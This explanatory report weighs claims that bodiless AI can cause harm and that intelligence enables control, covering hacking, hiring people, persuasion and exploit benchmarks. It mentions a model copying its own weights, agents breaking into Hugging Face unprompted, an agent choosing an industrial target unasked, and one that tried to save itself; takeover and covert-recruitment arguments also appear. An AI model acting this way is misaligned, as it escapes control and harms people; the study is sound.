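# Cyberthreats, physical threats and the claim that intelligence enables control

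## What is being claimed

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page by the Future of Life Institute, makes two claims that recur in discussions of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that an AI system needs no body to do harm, because a network connection is enough. The second is that greater intelligence brings control over less capable agents, as it did for humans over tigers. The Institute, a think tank whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

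The two sentences are about superhuman AI, or *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Out of context, they seem to apply to any AI system, including the ones people use today. Each was written in response to a particular mistaken belief, which explains much of its wording.

### The two sentences and the beliefs they correct

The first belief is that robots are the danger. The Institute had in mind newspaper stories with a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of the robots above a picture of an armed metal monster. In its view, such stories combine three misconceptions about dangerous machines: that they must be conscious, that they must turn evil, and that they must be robots. On consciousness, the Institute points out that a driverless car does the same damage to a pedestrian whether or not it feels anything. On evil, it compares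 humanity to ants living where a dam is planned, whom the builders destroy without hating them. On robots, it says that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble.

The Institute names four things that such an AI might do with the connection: outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate human leaders, and develop weapons that people cannot even understand. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article that Hawking wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had already listed the same four in almost the same words. An AI could do all of them without hacking into anything. The claim also covers physical harm, since weapons act on bodies. The Institute adds that even if robots were physically impossible, a very intelligent and very wealthy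 AI could pay or manipulate people to do its work without their realising it.

The second belief is that machines cannot control humans. The Institute describes it as related to the first. Anyone who pictures the danger as a robot will expect it to win by force or not at all. The Institute replies that "Intelligence enables control". It argues that humans control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger, and that if humans are no longer the smartest beings on the planet, "it's possible that we might also cede control".

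That last step is much more cautious than the slogan. The slogan is a general rule, so a few clear cases of clever agents controlled by less clever ones would count against it. The last step is only a claim that something might happen, which is harder to refute but also less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion page, ends the same argument with the question of whether humans can be sure of remaining in control if they are no longer the smartest.

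The claim that an AI can do great harm without a body depends on the claim that intelligence enables control. An internet connection carries messages, payments and designs. It is enough for an AI to do great harm only if sufficient intelligence can turn those things into influence over people who have hands, money and authority.

### A different claim about the near term

The Institute wrote that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI guessed it was still at least decades away. It cited a poll at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2045. Expected dates have since spread out more than they have moved in one direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that, if AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical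 occupation comes this century, it will come by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, found it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030.

The claim that cyberattack is the main near-term danger from AI is therefore a different one, even though the sentence about an internet connection may seem to support it. *Near-term* here means within about three years of December 2026. The near-term claim is about stolen data, stolen money and interrupted services, caused mostly by people who mean harm and use AI systems that exist already or soon will. The Institute's sentence is about an AI that pursues wrong goals of its own, at a later and uncertain date, and about whether humanity keeps control of its future.

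The two claims need separate evidence, because neither proves the other. Even if a superintelligence really could take over through a network in 2050, a hospital could not infer from that what criminals can do to its computers in 2027. Nor would a run of successful AI-assisted thefts in 2027 show that some later system could outwit governments. This holds even on the shortest forecasts, which put the two periods almost next to each other. At present, the two claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists harms from cybersecurity vulnerabilities among those with robust empirical support. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the experts had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

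It is also ironic to use the Institute's sentence to rank cyberattack first, because the sources that discuss the bodiless AI put a physical danger first in time. The 2014 article gives autonomous weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets as the near-term worry and economic upheaval as the medium-term one. The Institute's companion page likewise lists an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons as a short-term challenge. Both texts place superhuman AI later.

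### Terms

People often confuse these claims when they argue about AI risk because they use the same words for different things. The terms below help to separate how soon a harm may come, how bad it could be, and whether a person or the AI itself is behind it.

A *cyberthreat* is a harm that comes from breaking into, disabling or misusing computer systems, whatever its later effects. The term is broader than "cyberattack", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines in its glossary as a malicious attempt to gain access to a system. Malice suggests a human attacker, but a cyberthreat may also come from an AI system that no person directed to attack. A *physical threat* is a harm that comes from physical things such as weapons, robots, vehicles or pathogens.

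*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Their definition suits a company that wants to protect its own product, but the wider one is needed to include a government or armed group that builds a weapon and uses it as planned.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. "Pursues" need not imply awareness. In the Institute's example, a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the practical sense that having a target is the simplest explanation of how it moves. Misalignment also differs from plain error. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that takes many steps by itself toward a goal) that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a line, because it has no information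 that the line needs maintenance. They class this as a mistake, since the agent was doing the job its operators wanted, but doing it badly. They put harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault, in a separate category.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. An AI that reliably does what its user wants would also reliably help a user who wants to poison a reservoir. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle other techniques need not. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

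*Control* is the ability to determine what another agent does or what happens to it. People control wild tigers mainly in the second sense. They rarely decide where a tiger walks on a given day, but they do decide whether it has a forest to walk in. The phrase "losing control" tends to obscure who controls whom. If nobody can switch off an AI system, people have lost control of it, but the system has not necessarily gained control of them.

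*Power* is the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent can have a good deal of power but little control. For example, a saboteur who can black out a city has power, but cannot determine how the city's government responds.

### Channel and source

Two of these distinctions can be crossed: the channel through which the harm arrives, and who or what is behind it.

| | A person is behind it (misuse) | The AI is behind it (misalignment) |
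|---|---|---|
| **Through a network** | An intruder uses commercial AI models to break into government organisations | An AI model copies itself to new servers without permission |
| **Through matter** | Someone turns autonomous weapons on a crowd | A geoengineering system wrecks an ecosystem in pursuit of its assigned task |

The cells range from a real event to hypothetical ones. The intrusion took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The self-copying has a laboratory precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented to it as its own. That is far from escaping a company's real computers. The examples in the bottom row come from the Institute's companion page. The events are hypothetical, but the weapons already exist. The Institute adds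 that designers would make such weapons hard to switch off so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people might then lose control of a conflict they had started. A harm can therefore begin in the left-hand column and spread to the right-hand one.

The rows also overlap. Malware, which is software that damages or breaks into computers, could halt a pump at a waterworks and cut off the water supply, even though the attack consists entirely of data. Under the definitions above, this is a cyberthreat whatever its later effects, because the harm comes from a break-in. Someone could also make a pathogen with an AI model's advice, such as a laboratory procedure or a reason why an experiment failed. The model supplies only information, but this is a physical threat because the harm is an infection and nobody needs to break into a computer.

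The two cases differ in how much physical work is left for someone to do. Attacking the waterworks requires none, because the pump is already in place and runs on a computer's commands. Someone making a pathogen has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think these barriers still pose significant challenges for novices. Laboratory work is also still needed when AI does the design. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus, which infects bacteria and not humans, but the model produced only a design, and people still had to make the virus from it.

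The rule for sorting harms into cyber and physical can decide the result of a comparison before anyone looks at the evidence. Someone who classifies harms by their effects will count the dry taps as physical. Someone who classifies them by what the AI contributed will put the pathogen beside the malware, because the AI contributed information in both cases. This report classifies harms by the means used to cause them. A claim that cyberthreats are worse than physical threats, or the reverse, is reliable only to the extent that its author applies such a rule consistently.

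The Mexican intrusions include a real case near the border between cyberthreats and physical threats. *AI in the Breach* (2026), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several government organisations and a municipal water and drainage utility. According to an alert from WaterISAC, a security information service for the water sector, titled *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the intruder used AI to write and refine a 17,000-line script. The AI also identified an interface to the utility's *industrial control system*, the computers that run machinery such as pumps, as a valuable target, although the intruder had not told it to look for one. It then recommended and carried out an attempt to log in by trying likely passwords, which failed.

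If the passwords had worked, a cyberthreat might have had physical effects. A person chose to attack, but the AI found the most dangerous target unprompted, so the case is mixed on the other axis too. It still counts as misuse because the choice of target served the intruder's purpose, and there is no sign that the AI was pursuing a different one.

The two claims, and the newer one about the near term, raise separate questions. What can software affect in the world without a body? What have AI systems done to computer networks so far, and how much damage has resulted? How serious are the physical threats from weapons, robots and pathogens? Does greater intelligence bring control, as the tiger example is meant to show, or does an agent need other things first? If the soonest danger is not the one that could do the most harm, which should people work on first?

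## How software without a body can cause harm

A program on a network can only send and receive data. To do anything more, it needs something at the other end to turn that data into an effect. This could be another computer, a machine that a computer controls, a seller who ships goods when paid, or a person who acts on a message. Criminals, spies and armies have used all four routes successfully for decades. The dispute is about how far a program can get by each route before it reaches a step that it cannot complete by sending data.

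### Computers

Breaking into a computer means sending it data that it treats as a legitimate instruction, because its software has a flaw or the sender has somebody's password. The intruder can then do roughly what the rightful user could, such as read files, copy or scramble them, send messages in the user's name, and log in to other machines. An intruder can also stop the computer from working, which does the most harm when many people depend on it, as when hospital staff need it to see patient records.

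This route can fail for fairly ordinary reasons. The owner may repair the flaw, require a second proof of identity at login, keep backups, or notice the intruder before the job is finished. Even a highly skilled hacker gains power only over the things connected to the captured computer and the people who trust it. Someone who controls an accountant's laptop can do what the accountant can do, but if a colleague has to approve large payments by a separate means, the intruder cannot make them with the laptop alone. A step that cannot proceed without separate approval or a physical act is called a *chokepoint*.

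Unlike a human intruder, an AI system can run on the computers it breaks into, so each suitable machine it takes over could run another copy to work on the same task. Most machines are unsuitable, however. The largest models need many specialised chips working together, and these are mainly in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and have reason to check what is using it.

### Machines that computers run

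When a computer controls a pump, a motor or a circuit breaker, its commands can produce movement, pressure or heat. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010 and traced to an attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, proved that code can wreck equipment. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate one form of uranium from another and that break if they spin at the wrong speed. Stuxnet changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, so they had no reason to stop the machines. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most of them believe that the United States and Israel made it, though neither government has officially said so.

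Stuxnet, the best-known case of software destroying machinery, was not an AI system, and it is a weaker precedent for harm by an AI without a body than it first appears. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to enter the plant on a removable drive or other equipment that a person brought in, knowingly or not. The attack therefore needed more than "merely an internet connection", in the Future of Life Institute's phrase.

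Stuxnet's makers also needed to know the plant in detail. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of computers outside the plant but did very little to them, because it acted only where it found the specific equipment it was built to target. The damage was temporary, since Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

AI systems could plausibly make the knowledge easier to acquire, since reading manuals and working out how a plant fits together is desk work. They don't supply a person who will carry a drive through the gate. Many other sites are less well isolated than Natanz, and an intruder may not need anyone inside them. The attempt on the Mexican water utility proceeded without an insider until the passwords failed. Even with the right password, an intruder may meet protections that no command can alter, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets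 too high, or staff who know how to work the pumps by hand.

### Money

Money is the most flexible route to harm, because whoever accepts a payment seldom needs to know who is behind it or why. Software can use it to buy goods, rent computers or hire people. An AI system could in principle get the money by selling work, trading or stealing.

In the most direct test so far of an AI agent with a budget, the company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them. It also muddled the staff schedule and ordered large quantities of things the shop did not need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Other attempts have been smaller. Human Resources Director's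 *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports on an agent called Cass, which the mathematician Hannah Fry set up as an experiment.

Luna's $100,000 came from people who wanted it to have the money. An agent that acted against its owners would have to start without such backing. Bank accounts, leases and company shares belong to people or companies, and banks check who their customers are. An AI system that outsmarted the financial markets through its owner's account would make its owner rich. To control the money itself, it would need funds that the owner could not freeze. Cryptocurrency comes closest, since anyone or anything that holds the secret key to a wallet can spend from it. But a seller may want ordinary money, an invoice or a delivery address. For the purchases that would worry people most, such as regulated laboratory materials, the seller may also want a licence.

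### People who work for pay

AI agents with access to money can cause physical effects by hiring people, and some have begun to do so. The clearest documented case is modest. On 4 February 2026 a user of the social network X posted evidence that an AI agent had paid him $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid him to hold it. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил человеку* (2026) called it the first publicly confirmed payment of its kind. He had found the job on RentAHuman, a website launched that month where agents can post tasks for people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low, and paid somebody to deliver more.

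It is hard to establish how often the employer on RentAHuman is an AI. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7%) had been posted through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary website. People can use those channels too, so the 99 listings did not necessarily come from autonomous agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive evidence of agents acting alone, such as bursts of near-identical posts.

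By October the proportion looked much smaller. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a count by the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare, who found that 676 of 779 listings (87%) were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent or bot. But the labels may be a poor guide, because all 99 listings from the software channels in the February sample were also labelled "human". The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

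There is less doubt about the supply of willing workers, who outnumber the jobs. The 303 listings in February had drawn 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per listing, for a median payment of $25. RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to make money there in February and earning nothing.

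Some of those workers do not ask what a job is for. One listing, which gave no reason, offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and film it, and somebody did. This is decent evidence for the Institute's claim that an AI could pay people to do its work without their realising it, at least when the work is cheap, legal and odd. ITC.ua raised the worry that a harmful project could consist of errands that each look innocent to the person who runs them. The worry has some merit, though the errands that matter most in such a project tend to need a skill, a licence or a key, which a stranger hired for $25 rarely has. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote simple content rules that flagged about 17% of the February listings, with one false alarm. The site could have screened these out but at that time did not.

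Hiring someone for a real job involves legal obligations. At Andon Labs, agents have screened applicants, held phone interviews and offered jobs by themselves, according to Fortune (2026). But the shop workers' contracts are with the company, which guarantees their pay. An employee who received a strange instruction from Luna could call a person about it.

### People who are persuaded

An AI system without money would have to rely on argument, deception or threats. Researchers have carefully measured how persuasive AI arguments are, and the results are impressive in one respect but rather disappointing in others.

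The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It was first posted in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant either held a text conversation with a human persuader or an AI model, without being told which, or chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy proposals, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

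The human persuaders included winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The AI models still outperformed them. Across the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by about 14 points, 6 more than the debaters did. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the debaters' gap to about 4 points.

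The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. True and false claims persuaded people about equally well, and the number of false claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

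In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion had vanished, and so had the effects of both the AI models and the human persuaders on giving.

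These participants were paid to talk, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

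Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the underlying scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a smaller gap but still about tenfold. The covert effect was probably smaller because the chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

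Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that the difficulty is reaching people. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic consulting firm says that the firm sent more than 3 million text messages in the 2026 campaign, which led to more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or a little over one per 100 messages. Foreign influence operations around the November midterms also struggled to find an audience, according to researchers quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, although some of them cautioned that other operations may not have come to light. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, saying that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. That seems about right for elections so far, but elections may not be the right comparison for an AI looking for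 helpers.

### From a changed mind to a helping hand

Giving 21 pence more to a children's charity is an action, so it goes further than agreeing with a statement. But the charity was well known and respectable, the money came from a bonus received minutes earlier, and donors did not have to justify the gift to an employer or the police. Plugging in a drive or lending a bank account for an AI system would be secret, possibly criminal, and hard to undo. None of the experiments tested anything like that, and an ethics board would probably not approve one that did.

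The best evidence on whether AI can change what people do, not just what they think, comes from a separate pair of experiments with 14,779 British adults. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

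The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Packing the conversation with facts had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on action. The people who signed because of the conversation were mostly those who already supported the cause. So a 14-point shift in average opinion is a poor guide to how many people would do something for an AI. It may overstate the number, because people can agree without acting, or understate it, because some people already agree and would act if asked.

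A political campaign has to move a large part of the electorate, whereas an AI system looking for accomplices might need only a few, provided they have the right access. A response rate of 1% would ruin a campaign but suit a recruiter well. The recruiter's main risk is that someone reports the approach. If each person contacted agrees to help with probability *p*, reports the approach with probability *q*, and otherwise ignores it, there will be *q/p* reports for every recruit on average. The chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports is *p/(p + q)*.

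For the Porto errand, *p* was high and *q* was close to zero. For a serious crime, suppose that one person in 10,000 agrees and one in 1,000 reports the request. The recruiter would then face an average of ten reports for every recruit, and would have about a 9% chance of recruiting someone before the first report. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that somebody reads the reports and connects them, which does not always happen with reports of fraud. A clever recruiter would also improve the odds by choosing whom to approach and concealing the purpose. Still, the calculation shows why persuasion becomes harder to use without being detected as the requests get worse.

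Knowing what the persuader wants helps people resist. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants were shown, before the conversation, a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. An AI trying to recruit people would not show such a card, so this protection works only where the company running the chatbot adds the card or a law requires it.

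Researchers have tested deception and threats much less. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny through deception. The experiments mostly measure persuasion. Fraudsters and blackmailers have long used manipulation to get people to hand over money and break rules, and an AI system could presumably do the same.

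### Whether numbers would be enough

The cases described so far involve one agent or a few, and most are clumsy or harmless. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that the real danger comes from large numbers of AI systems. In the usual story, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence hacks, manipulates and invents far beyond human ability. Karnofsky thinks that story is plausible, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He supposes an AI system no better than a capable person working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies of it there would be.

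Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train it and 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on the same computers.

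The figure depends on that ratio, but the argument holds even if the estimate is far off. If a copy needed 100 times more computation to do a skilled person's work, there would still be 3 million copies, more than the US armed forces including reserves.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he discusses why they might in other essays. He argues that they could be dangerous without bodies by comparing them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about such a population. He adds that AI systems could recruit human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He doubts that people could stop them by switching off the servers, because a large population of AI systems would probably find some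 way to secure itself, and by then businesses would have built AI systems into much of the economy.

The comparison works well for the parts of each route that depend on labour. Searching software for flaws, studying the layout of a plant and holding millions of conversations are all work that 300 million tireless clerks could do. Numbers help much less at the chokepoints. However many agents there are, they still have to get a second signature where one is required, and they would still have needed somebody to carry Stuxnet into Natanz.

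Karnofsky in effect answers that the allies and the robots will be there because people will have supplied them for ordinary commercial reasons. His argument therefore depends heavily on how much access people give AI systems before anything goes wrong, and on the assumption that the systems would coordinate. Copies of one model would probably share inclinations, which would make it easier for them to act together. But investigators who caught one in the act would also learn a lot about the rest.

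Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI can get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people. They make this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. They also expect that companies may simply put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots.

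The crime boss is a weak comparison because he went to prison with an organisation already in place and with people outside who feared or loved him. An AI would have to build that from nothing. Two of the website's other examples bear more closely on how it might. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, even though the model had not been trying to win supporters. An AI-generated announcement also once brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The GPT-4o case suggests that attachment built up over months may influence people more than one brilliant argument from a stranger. The experiments did not test this kind of attachment, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

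Another version of the argument needs no exotic technology. Its proponents are replying to sceptics who see no plausible way for a computer program to end civilisation. They say that drones, malware, pathogens and robots are already enough to kill people on a vast scale, and that an AI would add the planning to use them together. In their account, companies and governments would hand over more and more control because their rivals were doing the same, and even if this took twenty years, the outcome would not change. This version is easier to defend than the Institute's picture of weapons that humans cannot even understand, because it doesn't depend on discoveries that may turn out to be impossible.

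Proponents often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which a small force won with steel, gunpowder and disease and used nothing the Aztecs could only have explained as magic. But Cortés, who arrived with no foothold, also had help from tens of thousands of local people, above all from Tlaxcala, who joined him because they hated the Aztecs and who did much of the fighting.

Ordinary weapons also have owners. Armies keep drones in depots, and dangerous pathogens are kept in locked freezers, so an argument that relies on existing weapons must include an account of how the AI comes to control them. The usual assumption is that people hand them over. Even with control of the weapons, an AI that killed the people who keep its power stations running would, for now, lose its own electricity.

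## What AI systems can now do to computer networks

AI agents are still clumsy at running shops or hiring strangers, but they are much less clumsy at breaking into computers. Researchers have measured this ability in some detail. In a real case in July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face without being told to, and the company running the agents did not realise it for nine days.

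### A test built from real flaws

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that could let an outsider do something forbidden, and an *exploit* is a working attack that uses it. A vulnerability often first appears as a crash when somebody gives the program an odd file. To turn the crash into a break-in, an attacker has to work out how the program's memory is arranged and then make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Security researchers have found this hard for decades, partly because software makers keep adding protections against it.

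*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents can exploit software flaws. Academic researchers designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to their models. The test has 898 tasks, each built around a flaw that once existed in real software. Of these, 520 come from 161 ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

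The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It does not receive the fix, which would reveal the cause. The target machine holds a secret string called a *flag*, which the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. To solve a task, the agent must submit the flag, and AI judges reading the record of its work must agree that it used the flaw it was given.

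Each agent had one attempt at each task, with a limit of two hours. The companies switched off their safety filters for the test, and the researchers switched off the standard protections on the target software. They then repeated the solved tasks with the protections on. These were the results in May 2026:

| Model | Tasks solved, protections off | Still solved, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
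| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The right-hand column is closer to what an attacker would face, because software in ordinary use normally has such protections. The protections stopped most of the exploits, but 45 working attacks on protected software is still a lot for one model in one run. The two-hour limit held back the best model. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

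GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, including the tasks it failed. At that rate, running the whole test costs about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working exploit.

Some agents also got in by a route that the researchers had not intended. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them, and Mythos Preview captured 226 but used the assigned flaw for only 157. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

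Wang and colleagues tested these models in a form the public does not get. When the researchers turned OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard instructions.

Some of the 898 tasks have no solution, because not every flaw can be turned into an attack. In its own later runs, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had answered correctly in many attempts. That implies that models answered each of the other 700 correctly at least once, compared with 239 tasks solved across all of the May experiments. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues also checked that the agent had used the right flaw, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the May scores are out of date.

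### How fast the ability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress by the length of task that a model can complete. It estimated how long a human expert would need for each task in a cybersecurity set, then calculated the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November it had estimated eight months. The newer rate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether those two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

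The estimate is rough because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The test is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep the results comparable over the years, but it later found that fixed limits of this kind can understate what models can do.

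Success on separate tasks does not prove that a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also built two simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the attacks they require, one of 32 steps on a company's network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system, the sort of target that Stuxnet hit. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

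Both simulations start with the intruder already inside the network, and nobody monitors the network or tries to remove the intruder. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security. Many organisations have weak security, but the result is little evidence of how well the model could attack a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

Newer models have improved further. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at a set of ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed nine of the ten at least once. Its score for exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, so this test, too, can no longer measure improvement. Its score for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. The newer model was therefore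 about as likely to be caught, which matters to anyone whose defence depends on noticing an intruder.

### Restricting the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The decision drew some suspicion, since a company can gain attention by calling its own product too dangerous to sell.

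In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

ExploitGym fits that verdict. It mainly measures exploitation, because the agent is told about the flaw at the start. Agents also captured some flags by other routes, which suggests some ability to find flaws. This is weak evidence, though, because the models may already have known about flaws in older versions of the software, as Wang and colleagues point out. An attacker whose model is good only at exploitation still needs somebody to discover the flaws, although published flaws that owners have not yet repaired are easy to come by.

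OpenAI later adopted a similar approach. At the start of September, it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

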